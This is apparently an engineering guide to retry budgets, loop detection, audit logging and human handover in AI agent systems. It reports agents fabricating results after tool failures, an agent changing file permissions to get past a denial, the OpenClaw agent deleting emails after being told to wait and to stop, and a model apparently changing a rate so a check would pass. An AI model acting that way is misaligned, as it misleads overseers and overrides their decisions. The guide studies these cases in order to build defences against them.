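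A retry budget caps retries across all tasks. Google limits each request to three attempts and also keeps retries below 10 percent of everything a client sends. When a data centre is rejecting most requests, the attempt limit alone lets traffic grow almost threefold, while adding the 10 percent cap holds it to about 1.1 times the normal level. Google also describes a simpler budget that allows a process 60 retries a minute, after which any request that needs a retry fails. For the invoice company, the 10 percent cap would permit about 110 retries on 1,000 first calls instead of 4,000.

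A circuit breaker goes further and blocks all calls to a service once too many have failed. It uses the failures of other tasks as evidence about this one. If the last fifty invoices all failed at the same database, the chance that the next fault will clear on a retry is far below 40 percent. After a pause, the breaker usually lets a trial call through to see whether the service has recovered.

The Amazon Builders' Library cautions that circuit breakers give a system a second way of behaving that is hard to test and can make recovery much slower. It favors a token bucket, where each retry uses up a token and retries continue only at a fixed rate once the tokens run out. Amazon's software offers both. One retry mode described in AWS's *Configure retry behavior in the Amazon SDK for Java 2.x* makes up to three attempts and switches retries off when many calls fail, but it assumes that the client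 talks to a single resource. A builder should keep a separate breaker for each service, because with a shared one, a failing warehouse database could block payments through a healthy bank.

When a budget runs out or a breaker opens, the harness should hold the waiting invoices and send one escalation to whoever runs the database. If it sent every invoice to a clerk instead, 1,000 reviews would cost 8,000 dollars, and the clerks can't repair the database.

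### How three attempts become 27

Retry limits multiply when several layers of a system each have one. Suppose the model requests a purchase order three times, the harness makes three attempts at each request, and the database library makes three attempts at each of those. The database receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls, even though no single layer has a limit above three.

In Google's example, four attempts at each of three layers turn one user action into 64 calls. The Amazon Builders' Library gives an example in which three attempts at each of five layers produce 243. An engineer writing for DZone describes a real platform where one request could trigger as many as 27 backend calls, because each team had set its retries by looking only at its own layer.

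The usual remedy is to retry at only one layer, and AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* lists retrying at several layers as a common mistake. Google retries at the layer directly above the one that failed. When that layer stops retrying, it returns an error that means "overloaded; don't retry", so the layers above don't start again. In an agent system, the harness is usually the best layer for retries because it can hold the attempt count, the budget and the payment token together. The builder then switches off the library's retries and has the harness pass the model the number of attempts so far.

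The model may call the tool again anyway, so the harness also needs to detect loops. The simplest signal is the same call with the same arguments failing several times in a row. When the triage library detects a loop, it tells the agent to try a different approach, and by default it escalates after three new plans. Exact matching misses loops where the agent changes one comma each time, so a builder might also count consecutive errors, or steps that brought in no new information. Some repetition is legitimate, such as checking every minute whether a transfer has cleared, and those calls need their own limit.

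A deadline for the whole task stops work that the other limits miss. Google recommends setting it once at the top and passing down the remaining time. If a task has 30 seconds and the first service uses 7, the next gets 23. This prevents lower layers from working on a request that the caller has already abandoned.

### What agents do when a tool fails

All these limits are triggered by visible errors. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested what agents do when tools fail with a visible error and when tools fail without one. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, gives an agent eight tools that work on real files, databases and a local web server. Each of its 30 multi-step tasks has a known answer and a second way to reach it.

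The researchers introduced nine types of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases were temporary, and each retry succeeded half the time. The other six were persistent, so retrying never helped. Four agents, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each did every task three times under each applicable fault, for 2,100 runs in total.

A judge model compared each final answer with the known one and marked it as correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported value stated as fact) or an honest failure. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, 32,000 dollars, as total revenue, when the true figure was 48,750. Overall, 45.6 percent of runs were correct, 17.3 percent were fabricated and 37.1 percent were honest failures.

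| Fault | Type | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Lasting | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Lasting | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Lasting | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Passing | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Passing | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Lasting | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Script error | Lasting | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
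| Not found | Lasting | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Passing | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Partial data led to far more fabrication than any other condition, including denied permission, probably because an incomplete table is easier to mistake for a full answer than a refusal is. Even DeepSeek-V4, which had the lowest overall fabrication rate at 5.5 percent, fabricated in 27.2 percent of its runs with partial data.

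Kaynar and colleagues tested the fault types on somewhat different sets of tasks, so they also ran a comparison that kept the task, the tool and the moment of the fault the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2 percent of runs after misleading partial data and in 16.0 percent after a message that the data was unavailable. For Llama 3.1 8B, though, the difference was small (37 versus 33 percent).

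Even when faults were temporary, agents got only 55 to 60 percent of runs right, although four retries would clear about 94 percent of such faults. Some of the failed runs may have involved tasks that the agents would have failed anyway.

### Whether retrying makes agents more honest

For the lasting faults, Kaynar and colleagues also sorted the runs by how often the agent repeated a call that had visibly failed:

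| Retries | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

The agents chose how often to retry and the researchers didn't set the number, so these results don't show that retrying makes agents more honest but less successful. Partial data produces no visible error to retry, so the fabrications it leads to are counted in the top row. Agents do tend to retry after a refusal, and those runs usually end in an honest failure however the agent responds. Among the runs with a refused permission or login, fabrication stayed between 11 and 15 percent regardless of the number of retries.

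The figures are evidence against the common suspicion that agents make things up because they have run out of attempts. In 554 of the 609 runs where the tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8 percent of those runs ended in fabrication. The agent repeated the call more often in only 55 runs, too few to show whether extra retries help. They couldn't have helped in this test environment, because each repeat returned the same kind of damaged data. A second copy of the same incomplete table might even look like confirmation. For faults like these, the harness needs to check the content, for example with the count test in SilentGuard, before any retry rule can apply.

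### Adding a monitor

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. After the first error, the monitor reviewed each step and could advise the agent up to five times, for example to stop repeating a call that would never work. Before the agent gave its final answer, code checked whether the answer's main values appeared in any tool output and recalculated simple sums and averages. The monitor model then judged only whether the answer addressed the right question. If an answer failed a check, the agent could revise it once.

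| | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |
| Monitor without the check for the right question | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |

Among runs where the agent gave an answer, the share of wrong answers fell from about 28 to 16 percent. Part of the gain may come simply from a stronger model giving advice. The monitor averaged 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps. Claude Haiku 4.5, already fairly capable, fabricated less with the monitor, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 points.

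The code checks replaced an earlier design in which the monitor model judged whether an answer was fabricated. That design rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. In 224 of those 324 runs it never acted, because it responds only to errors and none occurred. A total calculated from half the rows also passes a check against the rows the agent received. Telling the agents never to invent a value reduced overall fabrication to 13.7 percent but left it at about 40 percent after partial data, since the agents didn't detect that anything was missing.

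In a separate test, the researchers let agents change file permissions, which the main experiment had blocked. DeepSeek-V4's success rate after being denied permission rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent. A benchmark would count this as recovery, but in a company the agent may have overridden a decision about who can read the file. A builder who measures only finished tasks would reward the behaviour that led to the PocketOS deletion.

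### Leaving things in order

When retries run out and no other route is left, the agent has to stop the task. It should leave no half-finished writes, record the reason for stopping and name a person who is responsible for the problem.

Half-finished writes cause the most trouble. Suppose the invoice agent reserves money in the budget, sends the transfer and then marks the invoice as paid. What the harness should do depends on where the stop falls:

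- If the agent has only reserved the money, the harness releases it.
- If the bank has confirmed the transfer, the harness marks the invoice as paid. Otherwise the next day's run may pay it again.
- If the transfer timed out, the harness can't yet finish or undo anything. It marks the payment as unresolved, blocks any other payment for that invoice and gives the case to a clerk.

The reason should be specific enough to act on, such as "order database unavailable after four retries". The owner should be a person or a role with someone on duty, because a case in a shared queue can sit until the supplier complains. The triage library's hard stop raises an error immediately, without attempting further recovery, so the builder has to write the clean-up.

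When the harness stops an agent, it must also cancel everything the agent started, including work passed to other agents and calls still running. The people in charge need a way to do this when the agent system is down. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* recommends rehearsed procedures that staff can carry out without the agent infrastructure, and warns against storing the instructions in a system that depends on that infrastructure.

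### The agent that kept deleting emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, reported that an agent had deleted hundreds of her emails while she told it to stop. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program running on a Mac mini in her home. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting anyway. She sent it several messages from her phone, then ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

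Yue, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, said that her inbox was too large for the model's context, so the program compressed the earlier conversation to make room and lost her instruction. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her explanation may be incomplete, because Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that the agent later wrote that it remembered the rule and had broken it. As with PocketOS, though, the agent's own account is weak evidence.

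All the accounts rely on Yue's posts and screenshots. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete the emails, and PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* (2026) raises the possibility that none of it happened.

If the reports are right, OpenClaw's code recognised the bare word "stop" and would have aborted the run without relying on the model. Yue sent other wordings, including "do not do that", which went to the model as ordinary conversation. A release soon afterwards added phrases such as "please stop", according to the Openclaw Newsletter. That helps, but a person in a panic may still use a phrase the code doesn't recognise. A button that blocks all further tool calls would be safer, since it doesn't depend on wording or on how the model responds.

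The rule about asking first had the same problem, because it existed only as text in the model's context. Huang (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that this instruction was the only oversight mechanism. After the incident, the agent wrote the rule into a memory file that survives compression. The rule is still only an instruction, like PocketOS's rule against destructive commands, so the harness should refuse any deletion that has no recorded approval.

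Retry limits and circuit breakers wouldn't have helped Yue, because they count failures and every deletion succeeded. Huang argues that a series of individually permitted operations can add up to a result that nobody authorised. To guard against this, a builder can also cap successful actions, for example by holding the run for approval after ten deletions.

An emergency also changes the order of the clean-up. The harness should block new writes immediately and only then deal with the write already in progress, because hundreds more emails could go out while it waits for the agent to reach a clean stopping point.

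## Why silent retries undermine an audit

Nobody can check that a harness kept to its retry limits unless it recorded every attempt. A silent retry does not appear in the record that reviewers and later steps can see. It may still appear elsewhere, such as in a debugging file that the system deletes after a day, but that file won't help someone investigating a wrong payment a month later.

An auditor here is anyone who examines the agent's work afterwards, such as an accountant, a regulator or the engineer who built the system. For each step, the auditor needs to reconstruct what the system tried, what came back, what changed between attempts, and why the harness accepted the last result. Suppose the log for an invoice contains one line, "total read, checks passed". That line is nearly complete if the first attempt passed, but if it took four attempts, the log omits three rejected answers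 and the auditor has no reason to suspect they existed.

### What goes missing

Silent retries hide how often a service fails. Suppose a library sends each request up to three times and reports an error only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the error rate that the company sees is the cube of the real one:

| Requests that fail | Calls that visibly fail |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001% |
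| 10% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 12.5% |

If a service went from failing 1 percent of requests to failing 10 percent, the invoice company, at 1,000 calls a day, would see only about one error a day. If the log included every attempt, the change would be obvious early enough for a small repair. Real failures tend to come in bursts, so more of them would be visible than in this table, but the visible rate would still understate the problem.

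Failed attempts can also have side effects. If the agent adds a new supplier to the accounts system and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, a retry may create a second entry for the same supplier. If the log shows only one successful call, an auditor who later finds the second entry can't explain it from the log and may reasonably suspect fraud.

A silent retry also prevents an auditor from judging how much weight to give the final pass as evidence.

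### What a pass is worth on each attempt

Suppose an agent can solve 70 percent of its tasks and answers those correctly on 80 percent of attempts. It can't solve the other 30 percent, perhaps because the scans are unreadable. A checker accepts 95 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, and the harness retries until an answer passes, up to four attempts.

Out of 1,000 tasks, the first attempt gives 560 right answers, of which 532 pass, and 440 wrong ones, of which 44 pass. A first-attempt pass is therefore right 92 percent of the time. The harness then retries the 424 tasks that remain, but 270 of those are ones the agent can't solve. The later attempts go as follows, with the counts rounded:

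| Attempt | Tasks still open | Share that can't be solved | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Chance that a pass is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 30% | 532 | 44 | 92% |
| 2 | 424 | 64% | 117 | 30 | 80% |
| 3 | 277 | 88% | 26 | 25 | 51% |
| 4 | 226 | 97% | 6 | 22 | 20% |

The checker is as accurate on the fourth attempt as on the first. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that an acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the share of right answers the checker accepts divided by the share of wrong answers it accepts. Here that ratio is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. Before the first check the odds are 560 to 440, or about 1.27, and an acceptance raises them to about 12. Before the fourth check the odds are only about 0.027, because nearly all the remaining tasks are impossible, and an acceptance raises them to only about 0.26.

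In general, let *t* be the share of tasks that the agent can solve, *s* its chance of a right answer per attempt on those tasks, *b* the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and *a* the share of wrong ones. An attempt at a solvable task ends in rejection with probability *r* = 1 − *sb* − (1 − *s*)*a*. An answer that first passes on attempt *k* is then right with probability

*tsbr*<sup>*k*−1</sup> / (*t*(1 − *r*)*r*<sup>*k*−1</sup> + (1 − *t*)*a*(1 − *a*)<sup>*k*−1</sup>).

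If the log contains only "passed", all 802 accepted answers look alike, and each seems 85 percent likely to be right. Suppose a wrong answer costs 50 dollars and a review costs 8, so the escalation threshold is 1 − 8/50 = 0.84. Because 85 percent is above that threshold, the harness acts on all 802 answers, and the 121 wrong ones cost about 6,050 dollars. If the log also includes the attempt number, the harness acts only on the 576 first-attempt passes and sends the other 226 to a clerk. The total falls to about 4,000 dollars, with 2,200 for errors and 1,800 for reviews.

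Without the limit, the harness would retry until every task passed. This would add fewer than two right answers and about 197 wrong ones, but the log would show a pass rate of 100 percent.

### How uneven real tasks are

This depends on some tasks being much harder than others. If every task had the same 56 percent chance of a right answer on each attempt, a pass on any attempt would be 92 percent reliable.

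Researchers first studied this in programming. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write 200 solutions to each problem in a benchmark. They accepted the first solution that passed the benchmark's short tests, then used a much longer set of tests to check whether it was right. The more attempts they allowed, the larger the share of accepted programs that were wrong, because the models solved the easy problems within a few attempts and wrong programs were more likely to pass the short tests on the hard ones. This share rose steeply for some models and gradually for others, and the researchers couldn't explain why. If accepting a wrong program did four times as much harm as accepting a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was free.

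Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured how much a set of tasks can vary in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include at least one right answer 96 percent of the time. The actual figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, about a third, which is close to the 30 percent in the example above. Switching models may not help much either, since the success rates of Llama and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80 across problems.

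These are small models from 2024, and far fewer of the problems would be impossible for current ones. But an agent's work will always include some impossible tasks, such as reading the total from a scan when that corner of the page is torn off. As the agent gets better at everything else, these tasks will make up a larger share of the passes that come only after retries.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same effect in the selection of training examples. For a given problem, the chance that a passing answer is wrong depends on the model and the checker, not on the number of attempts. But more attempts make it more likely that some answer to a very hard problem passes, so more wrong answers to such problems end up in the data.

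The figures of 92, 80, 51 and 20 percent follow from invented inputs, so a builder shouldn't copy them. Iyengar's method estimates the real figures from a pilot, typically with 8 to 64 answers per task, the checker's verdict on each answer, and labels showing which answers were right. A harness that discards rejected answers loses much of the data needed to estimate how often the answers it passes are correct.

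### Checking the same answer twice

A harness can also rerun the check on the same answer. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from generating new answers. It proves its result about repeated checks only for the case where the harness runs a fixed number of independent checks on the same answer and accepts the verdict of a strict majority.

How strongly a pass supports an answer depends heavily on the rule for combining runs. Suppose the checker from the example runs three times on one answer, with independent errors. If the harness requires two passes out of three, it accepts about 99 percent of right answers and 3 percent of wrong ones, which multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by about 35. If it requires only one pass, it accepts 27 percent of wrong answers, and the factor is 3.7, compared with 9.5 for a single run. The log could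 show a single "passed" under either rule.

Even the majority rule gains less than this when the judges are language models, because their errors aren't independent. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted as correct by at least six of eight judges.

### Where retries disappear

Many retries happen in code that the builder didn't write. A client library is the package a program uses to talk to an online service, and many of them retry by default:

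- OpenAI's Python library makes up to three requests per call, according to a copy of its documentation hosted by Mintlify. It repeats the call after connection errors, timeouts, rate limits and server errors.
- The Python version of Google's library for its AI models retries temporary errors up to four times, with waits from about 1 second to 60, according to Google Cloud's *Retry strategy*.
- Pinecone, a database often used to store documents for language models, allows three retries, which makes four requests. Pinecone's *Retries and Resilience* warns that the setting counts retries and not attempts, which is an easy way for two logs to disagree by one.
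- Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, makes up to six attempts when a model provider limits its requests. Under the defaults in Strands Agents' *Retry Strategies*, the waits between them are 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 seconds.

In the last case, an agent could wait more than two minutes for a successful answer, and nothing in the answer would show why. The calling code normally receives only the final response, so the evidence record omits the earlier failures unless the builder collects them separately. Switching off the library's retries, which is the usual way to stop attempts from multiplying across layers, also solves this problem.

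A workflow engine, a program that runs a series of jobs and restarts the ones that fail, can lose the record of failed attempts too. If it keeps one status per job and overwrites it at each restart, a job that fails twice and then succeeds is recorded only as a success. Products and settings differ, so the builder should make a test job fail twice on purpose and check what remains in the log.

Error messages can also lose information as they pass from one program to another. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant in which three successive programs each stripped detail from an exhausted-quota error, until the alert contained only "502: Bad Gateway".

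The agent's closing summary can't fill these gaps. The model writes it from what remains in its context, so the summary can't include a retry inside a library and may not include a failure that the harness has since compressed away. It can also leave out failures that are still in context, since nothing requires the model to list them. When a tool returns damaged data without an error, the context often contains no sign that anything failed.

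### Testing into compliance

Drug manufacturers faced this problem long before language models existed. A laboratory that gets a result outside the permitted range for a batch of tablets could retest until a result falls inside it, then report only that one. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have found firms doing this. The agency's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) calls the practice "testing into compliance" and describes it as "unscientific and objectionable".

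The guidance isn't legally binding, but the regulations behind it require a written investigation of every out-of-range result. According to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, a 1993 court decision against Barr Laboratories requires companies to investigate such a result before they retest.

The FDA allows retesting, but it expects a written procedure to set the maximum number of retests in advance, and the laboratory shouldn't change that number after seeing the results. If a clear laboratory error explains the first result, the retest replaces it, but the laboratory keeps the original data and records the explanation. If nobody can find an error, there is no scientific reason to prefer a later passing result. The laboratory then reports every result, and the people who decide whether to release the batch must consider them all.

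Two of the FDA's examples show the value of reporting every result. In both, a drug must contain 90 to 110 percent of its stated strength. In the first, the initial test gives 89.5 percent, and seven retests all give about 99. The company might reasonably release the batch if a thorough investigation finds nothing wrong with it. In the second, three tests give 80, 85 and 105 percent. Their average of 90 is within the range, but results this scattered may not be reliable, and a report containing only the average, or only the 105, would not show the scatter.

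Most of this carries over to agents, but a laboratory retests the same tablets, while an agent that retries usually produces a new answer, which is closer to making a new batch. A manufacturer may make a new batch, but the FDA still expects it to investigate the rejected one, because whatever spoiled that batch may have affected others. Likewise, if an agent misreads a supplier's invoice and then gets it right on a retry, the misreading may have a cause, such as a new layout, that affects every invoice from that supplier.

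### An evidence record, field by field

The harness should write the record, because the model can leave things out. It should open an entry before each attempt and complete it afterwards. If the system crashes midway, the open entry shows that an attempt began and that its outcome is unknown. Each case should start with the retry limit in force and the date it was set, so that an auditor can see that the limit predates the first failure.

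Each attempt then needs the following fields:

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Attempt number | Counted from 1 for the step, across all routes and models |
| Started by | The agent, the harness or a library |
| Request | The exact input, with the versions of the model, prompt and tool |
| Change | What differs from the previous attempt, or "nothing" |
| Response | The full answer or error, before any program shortens it |
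| Resends | Network resends within the attempt, by type of error |
| Side effects | What the attempt wrote or may have written, and any payment token |
| Checks | Each check with its version, and whether it passed, failed or could not run |
| Verdict and rule | The class, and the rule that led to it |
| Next step | What the harness did |

Here is a filled-in case. A lift company has sent a scanned invoice for 40 hours of repairs. The purchase order sets no hourly rate, only a ceiling of 6,000 for the whole job. The harness allows three attempts to read the figures, and the model, prompt and tool versions stay the same apart from the change shown:

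| Field | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started by | Agent | Harness | Harness |
| Change | First attempt | Nothing | Prompt adds that the total must equal net plus VAT |
| Response | 40 hours at 100, VAT 1,000, total 5,600 | The same figures | 40 hours at 112, VAT 1,120, total 5,600 |
| Resends | 0 | 2, rate limit | 0 |
| Side effects | Reserved 5,600 in the budget, then released it | Reserved 5,600, release timed out | Reserved 5,600 |
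| Checks | Total: failed (4,000 + 1,000 is not 5,600) | Total: failed | Total: passed. Ceiling: passed. Same reading as before: failed |
| Verdict and rule | Needs more data: figures conflict, read the scan again | Needs more data: same rule | Needs a human: figures changed without new evidence |
| Next step | Retry | Retry | Escalate |

The third answer is consistent, since 40 × 112 = 4,480, VAT at 25 percent is 1,120, and the total is 5,600. Someone reading a log with only the last attempt would see a clean invoice below the ceiling. In the full record, they would see that the hourly rate went from 100 to 112 when the only change was that the prompt now included the rule the answer had failed. The model may have altered the rate to make the sum work. A clerk who checks the scan finds a smudged total of 5,000, which saves the company 600.

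The record also shows that the second attempt's reservation may still be open, so 5,600 of the repairs budget could be blocked for no reason. An auditor who saw only the last attempt would not know this.

Separate fields are more reliable than a written account of what happened, because an entry such as "Change: nothing" needs no interpretation. Kaynar and colleagues had two models read the records of 216 runs and sort the agent's behaviour into categories such as retry loop, drift and fabrication. The models chose the same category only 67 percent of the time. They agreed on 94 percent of runs when they only had to grade the final answer against the known one. An auditor who asks a model to explain a long log should expect the explanation to be similarly unreliable.

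### Tracing standards and the EU AI Act

Existing standards cover part of this record. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for recording what software does, includes a field called http.request.resend_count, which numbers each resend of a web request, whatever the reason. That is enough for the resends row if the library fills the field in. But it doesn't number the agent's attempts, because the count restarts with each new request, such as when the harness asks the model to read the scan again. The builder therefore has to add an attempt number to the trace.

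In the European Union, some builders will also have a legal duty to keep logs. The AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market and help the organisations that use it monitor how it operates.

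The duty hasn't started yet. It applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices and machinery, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* and *Article 113*. The EU postponed the first date from 2 August 2026 in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The Review's examples of Annex III uses include employment, education and credit assessment, but not paying suppliers, so the invoice company probably has no duty under Article 12. A firm that used a similar agent to screen job applicants probably would.

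Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention retries. The appliedAI Institute explains that the Act gives no specific list of the data to record, so the provider has to work that out from the risk assessment and the system's purpose. The one detailed minimum is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It covers the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result, but not the number of searches the system needed. A company could therefore argue that a log of final results is enough, but that argument is weak if its system often passes only on the third or fourth attempt, because the logs are meant to reveal that kind of risk.

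### What may be counted and what to keep whole

Many engineers would object that most retries are harmless. A rate limit that clears after four seconds doesn't affect whether the invoice is right, and logging thousands of such retries would make the few that matter hard to find. A drug laboratory can investigate every failure because failures are rare, but an agent system may have hundreds in one bad morning.

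The FDA's guidance allows a test method to require two or three measurements of the same preparation and report their average as one result. This is acceptable because the written method fixes the number of measurements in advance and limits how far they may differ. If they differ by more than that, the laboratory can't use the result.

An agent system can use a similar rule. The harness may reduce a failed attempt to a count if all of the following are true:

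- the next attempt sent an identical request;
- the failure was a passing one, such as a rate limit or a dropped connection, and returned no answer that a check could have judged;
- the call couldn't have changed anything, or the service ignores duplicates.

Two timeouts while reading a purchase order are logged as "2 timeouts, 9 seconds". Pinecone's library also retries writes, and these retries can be reduced to a count too, because repeating one of the writes leaves the database in the same state. Every other failed attempt stays in the log in full. This includes a rejected reading of an invoice, because it affects how much the next pass is worth, and a refused permission, because it isn't a temporary fault. It also includes a payment that timed out, which looks like an ordinary network error, because the money may have left the account.

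The counts need to include successful calls too, or nobody can calculate a failure rate. The builder should also set a limit for that rate in advance, for example 5 percent of calls in an hour, above which the harness keeps full entries for every failure, so that the detail is available for the hours an engineer is likely to investigate.

Full entries take less storage than one might expect. If each invoice takes ten steps and each entry takes 20 kilobytes, 1,000 invoices a day produce 200 megabytes of entries daily, or about 73 gigabytes a year. Agents that work with images or long documents could produce a hundred times as much. In that case, the harness can store each image or document once and have the entries refer to it.

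Privacy is a more serious objection, because full entries contain bank details, addresses and sometimes private letters. The company can keep this content in a separate store that few people can open and delete it after a fixed period, while keeping the attempt numbers, error types, check results and verdicts. The harness can also save a fingerprint of each document, a short code that changes if the document does, so that an auditor can confirm that a copy supplied later is the one the agent read. The fingerprint of something as short as an account number has to depend on a secret key, or anyone could find the number by trying all the possibilities. An auditor needs the content to judge whether a rejected answer was wrong, so the company should keep it at least until the supplier can no longer dispute the payment.

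## Handing a case to a human reviewer

The full evidence record lets an auditor reconstruct a case, but it is too long for a clerk who has five minutes to decide one. The harness should send the clerk a short handover with the facts that affect the decision and a link to the rest. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends saving the full context before notifying the reviewer. It also warns that showing only the proposed action turns the review into a formality.

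### Two handovers for the same invoice

Suppose the agent proposes to pay for the forty office chairs, but the bank account on the invoice differs from the one on file. A poor handover might read: "Chair invoice, 5,000. Order and delivery match. Bank details updated. Confidence 95%. Approve?"

The word "updated" suggests that someone has already confirmed the new account. The matching order and delivery show that the company owes the money, but not who owns the account. The clerk also gets no suggestion for how to check, so the easiest response is to approve.

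A good handover for the same invoice looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Does the new bank account belong to the supplier? (Yes, no, can't tell) |
| Proposed action | Pay 5,000 to an account the company has never paid before |
| Evidence for | The order lists 40 chairs at 100 each, which comes to 5,000 with 25 percent VAT, and the warehouse received 40 |
| Evidence against | The account differs from the one on file |
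| Attempts made | Two lookups of the order (the first timed out). One search of the supplier's file for a notice of new bank details, which found nothing |
| Uncertain | Whether the supplier changed banks or someone altered the invoice |
| How to find out | Call the supplier on the number in its file, not the one on the invoice |
| If nobody answers | A second clerk gets the case at 4 pm. The payment stays on hold, and the invoice is due in 12 days |
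| Can it be undone? | Probably not, once the recipient has moved the money |

The clerk can settle the question about the account with one phone call, and code can determine the next step from the answer. The possible answers include "can't tell" because a clerk who has to choose between yes and no may guess.

The proposed action describes an effect rather than a tool call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

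The builder also has to define what each answer covers. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, one interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent continued another way. For the chairs invoice, "no" should block any payment to the new account by any route, while "yes" should permit only this payment.

### Cited evidence and counterfactual checks

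A language model that writes the handover may cite records that don't exist or don't support its claims. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) tests a way to prevent this for money-laundering alerts, each of which an investigator must dismiss, monitor or escalate.

One system for investigating bank alerts first retrieves a small set of evidence, including the bank's policies, the customer's profile, the transactions and similar past cases, and gives each item an identifier. The model then recommends a decision, cites items for its claims, and lists supporting evidence separately from contradicting or missing evidence. It also lists what is unknown and what the investigator should do next. Code checks the citations, amounts and dates, and sends errors back to the model for correction.

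A model can cite real evidence that made no difference to its conclusion. Torres and colleagues therefore added counterfactual checks, which rerun a case with something changed. One kind changes a fact, such as whether the customer split a large sum into small deposits, to see whether the recommendation changes. The other removes an important piece of evidence, after which the model should stop citing it and adjust its reasoning or decision.

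| | Model alone | With retrieved evidence | With evidence and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that exist | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences whose cited evidence contains the stated facts | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Correct response to removed evidence | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Wrong amounts, totals or dates | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Invented policy | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| F1 for escalation | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

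Retrieval accounts for most of the improvement in citations, while the counterfactual checks help most with how the system responds when evidence is removed. Even the full system failed the removed-evidence test about a quarter of the time, so an investigator still can't assume that the cited evidence produced the recommendation. Code can keep the 2 percent of citations that point to missing records from reaching the investigator by holding back any handover that contains one.

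The results come from synthetic data, and no experienced investigator judged whether the explanations were useful. A sentence counted as supported if the cited item contained the same names and numbers, which doesn't show that the item justifies the claim.

The invoice company could run both checks with little extra computation. If the harness removes the delivery record and the agent still says that the chairs arrived, the agent's claim did not depend on the record it cited. If changing the account back to the one on file turns "needs a human" into "safe to proceed", the handover can list the account as the only open question for the clerk. The system could find such a change for only 58 percent of alerts, so this field will sometimes be empty. Torres and colleagues suggest running the full procedure only for risky or ambiguous cases, since each check requires another model call.

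### What reviewers overlook

A reviewer can miss an error even when given accurate evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants could read a detailed list of the agent's steps and look at screenshots, but they and the agent still got 16 of 31 attempts wrong. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

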